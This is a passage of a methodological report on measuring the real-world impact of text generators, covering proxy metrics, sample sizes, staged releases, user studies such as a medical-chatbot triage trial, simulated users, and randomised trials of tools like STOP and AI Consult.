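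In Braun's study, a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a false success. Staff took an average of 199 seconds per email before the company switched on the language features and 159 seconds afterwards, which looks like a saving of 20%. But the number of emails had risen, so Braun added another period with the features switched off, and the average fell further, to 145 seconds. Staff seem to have worked faster because they had more emails to handle.

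### Goodhart's law and business indicators

Reiter's claim that impact evaluation escapes Goodhart's law is partly right. Fitting a model to a test can raise its score but can't reduce the number of mistakes in a hospital's records.

Most companies, however, measure impact with business indicators, which are only proxies for what people care about. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or evaluate language generators and surveyed 61. For deployed systems, interviewees mentioned clicks, engagement and how often users accept a suggestion. In the survey, 89% considered usage-based measures reliable. But a person with an eating disorder might click eagerly on dieting tips, so the version of Tessa with the most engagement could be the most dangerous one.

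An indicator can also improve while the outcome it stands for does not. Suppose hotel staff spend *t* minutes on each reply, a share *r* of replies fail to solve the guest's problem, and guests write again until one solves it. Staff time per solved problem is then *t*/(1 − *r*). If a generator cuts *t* from 3 minutes to 2 but raises *r* from 10% to 40%, time per reply falls by a third, but time per solved problem stays at 3.3 minutes and guests have to write more often.

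The same can happen with measures of how users feel. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. People felt about 2.5 percentage points better right after talking to the relationship-seeking chatbots, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions and brought no lasting benefit to their psychological or social health. A company that chose between the two by users' mood after each session would pick the relationship-seeking chatbot, even though its users would end up no better off.

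A reader of Reiter's blog asked whether profits and sales also count as real-world utility. They do for the seller, and a shop that wants to know whether better translations sell more goods can measure sales directly. But sales figures only partly show whether customers bought what they needed.

Reiter makes a stronger argument in the same discussion. Doctors also use quick substitute measures, but medicine has enough studies of final outcomes to check which substitutes work, while research on language generators has too few. This suggests that a team running an expensive study should measure the final outcome once, together with several quick indicators, and then use the indicators that predicted it. The team should repeat the check after optimising an indicator for a while, because developers may have found ways to improve it that don't help users. In the meantime, it can pair each indicator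 with another that would get worse if developers took an obvious shortcut, such as minutes per reply with the share of guests who write again.

### How many people a study needs

Harm is often rare, which makes it expensive to study. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it is

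*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two proportions. Suppose that the current chatbot harms 2% of its users and the team hopes that a new version harms 1%. Then *n* = (0.337 + 0.145)² / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group. If only 37% of participants return for the final assessment, as in the Character.AI survey, the team has to recruit about 6,300 for each group.

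The sample size needed depends heavily on how common the harm is. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same formula for patients with broken ankles, where detecting a difference between 5% and 10% in the need for further surgery takes 433 patients per group. Detecting a drop in the rate of a harm from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 per group.

A study can be much smaller if it measures an earlier step. Suppose the 2% arises because 20% of users follow risky advice and a tenth of those come to harm. If the new version halves the share who follow the advice, a study needs only about 200 people per group to detect the fall from 20% to 10%. But the smaller study shows a fall in harm only if following the advice is as dangerous with the new version as with the old. If the new wording deterred healthy users but not those with an eating disorder, just as many people would be hurt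 even though fewer followed the advice.

### What a run without harm shows

A team may test a generator in 3,000 conversations and find no harm. If the true rate of harm per conversation is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The result makes rates much above 0.1% unlikely but is compatible with any rate below that. In general, when *n* cases produce no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

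If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a service with a million conversations a month would have 1,000 harmful ones each month. Reiter considers harmful output in 0.1% of cases unacceptable for a medical system, so 3,000 clean conversations, which put the upper limit on the harm rate at about 0.1%, would not be enough to approve one. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the team would need 30,000 clean conversations.

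The limit can also be too low if harm goes undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations, the limit for 3,000 conversations doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The rule applies to subgroups as well, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 150 of the conversations were with vulnerable users, the limit for those users is 3/150, or 2%.

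The result also depends on whether the team counts messages, conversations or people. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to stop harmful replies before participants saw them. After reading the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one. The rate per person was about ten times the rate per message because each person received many messages. For the same reason, a team learns much less about the risk to a new user from 3,000 conversations with 100 regular users than from 3,000 conversations with 3,000 people.

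### How often researchers measure impact

Few published studies can help a team with these choices. Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, which held 105,850 papers in March 2025. He used keywords such as "A/B test" and "deployed" to find 537 papers, 41 of which gave figures on a system's impact in real use. He had found four more by going through one conference's industry papers, which brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

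He estimated 0.1% to allow for papers that the keywords missed. Four of the ten impact papers from that conference contained none of the keywords. Correcting for this alone would give about 0.06%, so the rest of the increase is his judgement. He puts the plausible range at 0.05% to 0.2%. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the impact study at least half a page and a table or figure. Some of the others spent pages on metrics and only a few sentences on what happened among real users.

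Studies that involve people seldom measure effects on them either. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers with human evaluations and found that 153 used only intrinsic evaluation, 7 used only extrinsic evaluation and 13 used both.

Companies seem to evaluate systems with real users more often than the literature suggests. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents outside academia said they evaluated systems with users in real service, compared with 12% of academics. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, but company staff have also told Reiter that they run such evaluations and may not publish them. He adds that companies are especially reluctant to publish bad results about their own products. The published studies are therefore probably too favourable.

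Reiter names several barriers to evaluating impact. Many researchers have never learned how to do it, the studies take time and money, and academics usually need a partner who can put the system into service. He thinks the field's culture may be a bigger barrier, because researchers are used to comparing many systems on one test set, which is rarely possible in real use.

### The case for benchmarks

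Benchmarks avoid most of these difficulties. They are inexpensive to run, other teams can repeat them, and they don't expose readers to bad texts. Reiter himself credits test-set evaluation with driving progress in speech recognition and machine translation.

Sample sizes help explain that success. If a change to a model cut the rate of harm by a twentieth, from 2% to 1.9%, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each group to detect it. Yet 14 successive cuts of a twentieth would roughly halve the rate, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. A developer who tested every change in a trial would miss these improvements. A benchmark can detect smaller differences because it gives both versions the same inputs, and the developer can run it again the next day. The benchmark is useful here only if harm falls when the score improves, and developers often don't know whether it does.

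Another argument is that development moves too fast for long trials. A reader of Reiter's blog pointed out that a new drug takes years to develop, so a long trial is proportionate, whereas rewriting a prompt takes minutes and can change a model's behaviour considerably. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek likewise call automatic metrics a structural necessity during development. Reiter accepts this argument for product development but not for scientific claims that a system works.

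*Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020) recommends extrinsic studies, but warns that their results depend on so many factors that one can always question how far they generalise. Results from a trial in one hospital may not hold in another, and the provider may have replaced the model since the trial. Reiter also wants a mixture of evaluations that includes benchmarks, and he expects most studies to go on using simpler and cheaper methods.

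### An order for the studies

The team can combine these methods, starting with those that put nobody at risk and showing the replies to more people only as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | Who sees the replies | Result that should stop the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Nobody outside the team | Clear failure at something the product needs |
| Test on the setting's own cases | Judges who know the readers' norms | A reply that crosses a safety limit, or too little acceptance in any group |
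| User study | Volunteers who have agreed to take part | People do worse than with the alternative, or misunderstand advice in a dangerous way |
| Limited release | A small share of real users | A serious injury linked to a reply, or a rate of harm above the agreed ceiling |
| Monitoring | All users | The same, or a change that makes the earlier evidence out of date |

The team should write down the limits before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to excuse a failure when the product is nearly ready. After stopping, the team usually corrects the fault and returns to the earliest stage that could have revealed it, using new test cases.

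A small pilot can protect people in the main study. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations. They noticed that the model sometimes made a conversation more emotional, so they changed its instructions and tested the change internally before they began the main study.

The rule of three can help set the size of each release. If 300 people have used the generator without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1%, so a release to 1,000 similar people could harm up to about ten. After 3,000 people have used it without harm, a release to 10,000 has the same limit of about ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. A team could accept ten puzzled hotel guests, but if the harm is a relapse, it needs stronger evidence from the earlier stages or a human to check each reply. The calculation doesn't hold if the new users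 are more vulnerable than the volunteers were.

An early stage of testing can also reject a good generator. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 47% of the practitioners who used crowd workers as raters usually did so only for models that had already done well on automatic metrics. This saves money but can exclude the model people would have preferred. A weak benchmark score justifies rejection only when the benchmark tests something the product clearly needs.

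Not every product needs every stage. A simple test is enough to reject a generator that recommends dieting on an eating-disorder service. It may also be enough to approve one when mistakes are minor and easy to correct, as when a receptionist checks each draft about breakfast times before sending it. If earlier studies have shown that a test predicts the outcome for the same use, the team can rely on that test for small updates.

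### When an experiment would be wrong

Researchers normally have to get informed consent from participants and keep the risks in proportion to what they expect to learn. Akbulut and colleagues had approval from an ethics board. After the study, they told participants which version of the chatbot they had used and why, and offered to delete their data. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support.

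Such precautions also limit what a study can show. Because Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful replies and held a single session with members of the general public, their trial can't estimate what unfiltered advice would do to people in crisis. They write that deliberately varying the severity of participants' problems would have been ethically very challenging.

Experiments in live products are also difficult because users may not know that they are taking part. Few hotel guests would object to receiving one of two polite replies at random, but randomly withholding a crisis number from people who mention suicide would be indefensible. According to Reiter, Article 60 of the EU's AI Act waives many of the Act's restrictions for systems being tested in real use, but an experiment that the Act allows may still be unethical.

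Researchers generally consider random assignment acceptable when experts don't know which option is better. If experts have good reason to think one version is dangerous, researchers shouldn't give it to anyone just to measure the harm. They can instead compare current practice with a change that experts expect to help, such as an added warning.

When even that is too risky, the team has to accept weaker evidence. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes how researchers tested BT-Nurse, a system that summarised 12 hours of a patient's data for hospital nurses. They ran it on a ward with live data but could not ethically run an experiment on how well nurses worked with it. Instead, they asked the nurses whether the summaries were understandable, accurate and useful for care. For a chatbot like Tessa, clinicians could pose as patients. If they received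 the dieting tips that Maxwell received, the team would have enough reason to withdraw the feature without waiting to see whether any patient relapsed.

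## Testing with recruited users before release

In a controlled user study, researchers give volunteers a realistic task before the product is released and randomly assign some of them to use the generator.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. When three language models received written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models to work through the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than a control group without the chatbots.

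### Designing the study

The scenarios should contain the difficulties that users will face in real life. Bean and colleagues described symptoms in everyday language and added details about the patient's life and medical history, some of which didn't matter. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Because the scenarios included more than the relevant symptoms, participants had to work out which facts to tell the chatbot.

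Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the answer key, and their review checked that the scenarios made sense to people who hadn't written them. Because the scenarios were new, the models could not have memorised the answers in training.

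Participants should resemble the product's users in any way that could change the result. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults through Prolific, an online panel, in proportions that matched the UK population. Such a sample suits a chatbot that anyone can use, but it would include few of the people most at risk from one like Tessa.

Participants' motivation matters too. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, so that participants would try as hard as people who want to know the answer. Online participants may also get a language model to do the task for them. Reiter warns of this among crowd workers who rate texts, and in a user study it would make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

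Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured, such as how patiently people read. Bean and colleagues assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or the control group. The researchers did not tell people which model they were using. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and recruitment continued until every group had given 600 answers.

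The control group should do whatever people would do without the product. In this trial, participants in this group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the British National Health Service's. Search engines seldom showed AI-written summaries at the time, so a team repeating the trial today would have to decide whether to allow them. If the summaries were allowed, the trial would measure what the chatbot adds to the help people already have. Blocking them would instead compare the chatbot with ordinary web pages.

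Before collecting data, researchers should preregister the study by publishing the planned outcomes, sample size, exclusions and analysis. Otherwise they could try several analyses and report only the most striking one. In this trial, two of the models sometimes failed to respond, so Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants and changed the rule for when to stop recruiting. They disclosed the change, and also that they had added the tests without human participants after preregistration. The comparison with the control group is therefore stronger evidence than the later attempts to explain its result.

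Exclusion rules can bias a randomised study if they affect one group more than another. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a registered trial with 6,360 participants that compares the model DeepSeek with a search engine. The researchers exclude people who finish in under 180 seconds with the search engine or under 360 seconds with the model. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but if people who rush give worse answers, the stricter limit could remove more bad answers from the chatbot group. Reporting the results for everyone assigned to each group would show whether the exclusions changed the findings.

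### Scoring decisions instead of impressions

The main score should measure what users decided or understood, because they may like a generator that doesn't help them. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they did no better at choosing care and were worse at naming conditions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all favourably, while five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm.

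Bean and colleagues scored each choice of care by whether it matched the doctors' answer. They counted a list of conditions as correct if at least one appeared in the answer key, using a matching program that allowed for misspellings. They set the program's tolerance using 200 answers they marked by hand, on which it accepted two wrong answers and rejected two correct ones.

Scoring the conversations themselves takes more judgement. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated the models' communication skills in 12 of the trial's conversations. When a model gave no response, one expert took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility. A team that wants such ratings should agree in advance on how to treat cases like this.

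The study should also include cases in which the generator is wrong. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 90% when the generator gives them a correct answer and 30% when it gives them a wrong one. If the generator is right 86% of the time, their overall accuracy rises to about 82%, but their accuracy halves when the generator is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who answered 16 questions each. The researchers had not warned them that the model's answer would be wrong on some questions. Participants should be told afterwards which answers were wrong, so that they don't continue to believe them.

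### From the model's knowledge to the user's answer

The models had far more information about the scenarios than their users' answers showed. Bean and colleagues measured how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
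| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

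The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency, but a doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache started, so the model's failure to ask seems more serious than its inconsistency.

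The second drop occurred between the conversation and the final answer. Roughly half or more of the people whose conversation included a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

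The scoring may exaggerate the total drop. Since one correct condition was enough, a model that answered a direct question with five conditions had more chances to be right than a person who wrote down one. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since both groups answered the same question. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 33% of chatbot users named one, for example, about 46% of the control group would have.

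People chose the right level of care about equally often with and without a chatbot. Around 43% of choices were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbots could still have improved or worsened these choices by a few percentage points without the difference being detected. With 600 answers per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and slightly more because many people answered twice.

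A team with these results should not release the chatbot as a tool for recognising illnesses, because people did worse with it than with the alternative. Based on the step-by-step figures, the team could have the chatbot ask about missing symptoms before it gives advice, and end by clearly stating which conditions are most likely and what to do.

### What exams and simulated patients would have predicted

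Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They selected 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA benchmark, all about the conditions in their scenarios. They then compared each model's exam score on a topic with the accuracy of the people who used that model for the matching scenario.

The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario for choosing care, and in all 30 for naming conditions. The two measures were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

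The size of the gap is convincing, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence. Some topics had few questions, such as tinnitus with only six, where a single answer moved the score by 17 points. This kind of noise hides real correlations. The comparison was also mainly about which scenarios people found difficult, and three models are too few to tell whether exam scores would help someone choose the best model for the public.

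Chang and colleagues took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In their preregistered study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others after talking to GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If people had simply reproduced the model's performance, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

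The difference between the two models also shrank when people used them. Tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but its users were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than Llama's users. People lowered their results by asking ambiguous questions, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. The difference between users' results is more useful to a company deciding whether to pay more for the stronger model.

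Part of the mismatch came from the answer format. Many benchmarks let the model reply only with a letter, and scores obtained this way differed from people's results by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as they do in a chat, the difference fell to 10 points. Their study was more encouraging about chatbots than the medical trial, because people answered mathematics questions better with GPT-4o than without it, though not as well as GPT-4o did alone.

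Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models about a scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%. A developer who compared the first figure with the human control group would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots helped people recognise conditions. The real participants who used them recognised conditions less often than the control group did.

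The simulation also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. When the simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care, whereas real people's choices varied.

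### Whether the result still holds

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. Those models alone already succeeded at naming conditions 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could barely help there. It might help more with choosing care, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. To help people name conditions, newer models would have to converse better, for example by asking when the headache started.

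Some tests of newer systems don't include users, so they can't show whether this has happened. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* compares a specialised version of ChatGPT with physicians' judgements on 60 written cases. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the test's format affects how often such a system appears to fail, but it didn't include users either.

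In a written case, someone has already turned vague complaints into a clear medical problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "preformulation gap" and tests, among other things, whether newer models ask key questions first. People may welcome such questions, since laypeople in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued a model that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

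Researchers are now testing whether this approach improves decisions. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, began in July 2026 with a planned enrolment of 220 people. One group uses a version of GPT-4o instructed to ask clarifying questions and then list possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended level of care. The other uses the standard version. Both groups use the same model, so the trial can isolate the effect of the instructions, but GPT-4o is old, so the results won't show how people do with the best current models. The Chinese trial with DeepSeek has finished, but its registry entry gives no results.

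*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots with people preparing for their own medical appointments. The study, offered to 5,960 American adults, compared a chatbot with few instructions to two versions that followed a structured plan. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They reported this just after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the appointments went better.

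Results also depend on what users already know. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know which findings to report and which suggestions to take seriously, so a study with them would give a misleading picture of how the public would do.

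Role-play may also have affected the results of Bean and colleagues. People with a real headache would probably try harder and could answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, but pain or fear might make it harder for them to explain what is wrong. The comparison between the groups is less vulnerable to this problem than the accuracy figures are, because both groups played roles. Still, illness could change how people use a chatbot more than how they use a search engine. The scenarios also covered only ten common conditions, and the comparison could differ for rare ones.

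Reiter describes the trial as a good example of impact evaluation, but would ideally have real patients ask about their own health. By this report's definitions, the trial is an extrinsic evaluation and not an impact evaluation, because nobody's care depended on the answers. It gives strong reason to test medical chatbots with people, but we can't tell from it whether today's chatbots are better or worse than a web search.

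### Making simulated users more realistic

Developers still have good reasons to want simulated users, because a language model can hold thousands of conversations overnight without putting any real person at risk. The failure of one simulated patient, played by GPT-4o with one set of instructions, doesn't rule out better simulations.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer, so scores obtained with different simulated users aren't comparable. Testing with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

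*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones. The simulated users were easier to serve, which inflated success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. Seshadri and colleagues found that the error can go in either direction, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score.

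The errors of simulated users also vary between groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that they were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A team that relied on simulations could overlook problems in the same communities that toxicity classifiers and pooled ratings already work poorly for.

Developers often check simulated users in ways that don't address these problems. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five of the project's own experts rated how realistic six models seemed as users, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5. For *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), researchers used a model to check the medical facts that simulated patients mentioned, and it judged that 96.6% agreed with the patients' profiles. These checks can rule out a patient who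 invents symptoms, but not one who seems realistic and states every fact correctly, yet mentions something that most real patients would leave out.

Data from real conversations can improve simulated users. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users that reveal information gradually, with behaviour based on patterns in 10,965 conversations between people and chatbots. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of the data from their own study. On questions it had not seen, this training raised the correlation with real users' accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26.

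Training can also make simulated ratings more accurate. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing documents. Its trained simulators predicted those people's ratings better than models that were only instructed to act as users. Such simulators are useful for estimating satisfaction, but the results for GPT-4o's users in the medical trial show that satisfaction does not always accompany good decisions.

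These methods need data from real people, so they can extend a user study but can't replace the first one. After that study, a team can run the simulated users on the same scenarios and check whether, in each group of users, they fail in the same scenarios as real people, for the same reasons and about as often. If they do, the team can use them to screen small updates. It should test with people again after a major change, because simulated users that imitate conversations with one chatbot may not react realistically to another that asks more questions.

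### Tests of summaries and writing suggestions

User studies are just as useful for other kinds of generated text, though the outcome and the comparison have to fit the task. An early example is *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet and colleagues, 2009), which tested BT-45, a program related to the BT-Nurse system described earlier. BT-45 summarised about 45 minutes of a baby's monitoring data. Doctors and nurses decided what to do in past cases, away from the ward, so their mistakes could not harm a patient.

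The participants saw the data as graphs, as a summary by the program or as a summary by human experts. They made better decisions with the experts' summaries than with the graphs, but did only about as well with the program's summaries as with the graphs. If the researchers had compared only the program's summaries with the graphs, they might have concluded that written summaries don't help. The experts' summaries showed that text could help and that the program's writing needed to improve.

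A user study can also identify an automatic metric for later use. In the study of mock consultations described earlier, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco and colleagues compared 18 automatic metrics with the judgements of five clinicians, who had corrected computer-written notes on 57 consultations. A simple count of the characters that differ between two texts predicted those judgements at least as well as common metrics based on language models. Developers of similar software could use this count between user studies, although it might work less well for notes with different kinds of errors.

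For a writing assistant, the important effect may be on what users write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 118 people from India and the United States to write about their cultures, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western style and improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'.

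Judges who rated the suggestions one at a time could easily have missed this. Each suggestion might be polite and fluent, and a user who accepts it has in a sense approved it. Researchers can see the effect only by comparing many texts written with and without help, separately for each culture.

### When a user study lowers an estimate of harm

User studies can also show that a generator is less dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest. As in the medical trial, people often can't put a model's knowledge to use. This is a problem for people seeking medical advice, but it is reassuring when the concern is that a model could help someone do something dangerous.

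*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Anyone who estimated the risk from the models' knowledge alone should lower that estimate for novices using these models.

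How far to lower it is less clear. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, which could matter a great deal if the possible harm is severe. Experienced people may also get more out of a model, as the medical students did. And models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so a developer would have to repeat the trial to rely on such a result for a new model.

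## Comparing groups in real use: randomised trials, A/B tests and before-and-after studies

The volunteers in Bean and colleagues' study acted out illnesses they did not have. Once a generator is in use, its readers make real decisions, and a team can measure how those decisions turn out. But nobody can observe the same person with and without the generator at the same time, so the team has to estimate what would have happened without it, either from other people or from the same people at another time. Anything else that differs between the groups or periods being compared and also affects the outcome is a confounder, and the team may mistake its effect for the generator's.

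Three designs deal with confounders in different ways. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the generator and then follow everyone to an outcome. An A/B test also assigns users at random, but inside a live product, and usually measures outcomes that the product already records. A before-and-after study compares a period before the generator was introduced with a period afterwards. Of the 45 papers with figures on real-world impact that Reiter found, 37 used A/B tests and six reported on users without any comparison. Only one described a before-and-after study, and only one, Reiter's own, described a clinical trial.

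### Tailored letters to smokers

Reiter's trial tested STOP, a program that wrote letters advising people on how to give up smoking. It had four steps:

1. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers, who all filled in a questionnaire about their smoking.
2. They divided the smokers at random into three groups of about the same size.
3. They sent one group letters that STOP had tailored to each person's answers. Another group received a fixed letter, which the team had made by editing STOP's default text. The rest received only a letter thanking them for taking part.
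4. After six months, they asked the smokers whether they had stopped and checked the answers with a saliva test for traces of nicotine.

If smokers had been able to request a tailored letter, those most determined to quit would probably have done so, and they would have been more likely to quit whatever it said. Random assignment spread these smokers roughly evenly across the groups. The saliva test guarded against another bias, since people who had received a personal letter might have felt obliged to say they had quit.

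The fixed letter had the highest quit rate, though perhaps only by chance. Without it, the researchers would have compared STOP only with the thank-you letter, and could not have told whether a higher quit rate among STOP's readers came from the tailoring or from receiving advice by post.

The trial does not prove that tailoring has no effect. If about 4% of each group had quit, for example, the difference between two groups of 850 would have a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points, so tailoring could have helped one smoker in 100 without the trial detecting it. The smokers also knew which group they were in, which may have changed how hard they tried to quit. Still, the best estimate favoured the letter that needed no program, so a health service had no reason to pay for a program.

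### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit, and the model returns a colour and written advice. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice the officer can choose to open, and red opens a window the officer has to acknowledge. The officer makes every decision, so the advice can help patients only if the officer acts on it.

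*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the decision support tool, AI Consult, to a random half of the officers at each clinic. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

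The model also ran silently for the officers without the tool, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. In the first month, officers who saw the red warnings left the problem uncorrected almost as often as officers who did not. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told individuals how they compared with colleagues, and the effect of the tool grew. The study therefore measured the effect of the software and the management campaign together, and a clinic that only installed the software would probably see a smaller effect.

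Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. A team that used only a model judge would have overestimated the benefit.

Both kinds of rating depended on written notes. AI Consult points out gaps in those notes, so it might improve them more than it improves care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

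Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an almost identical tool by measuring patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, 52 randomly chosen officers worked with AI Consult and 51 worked without it, and the researchers enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

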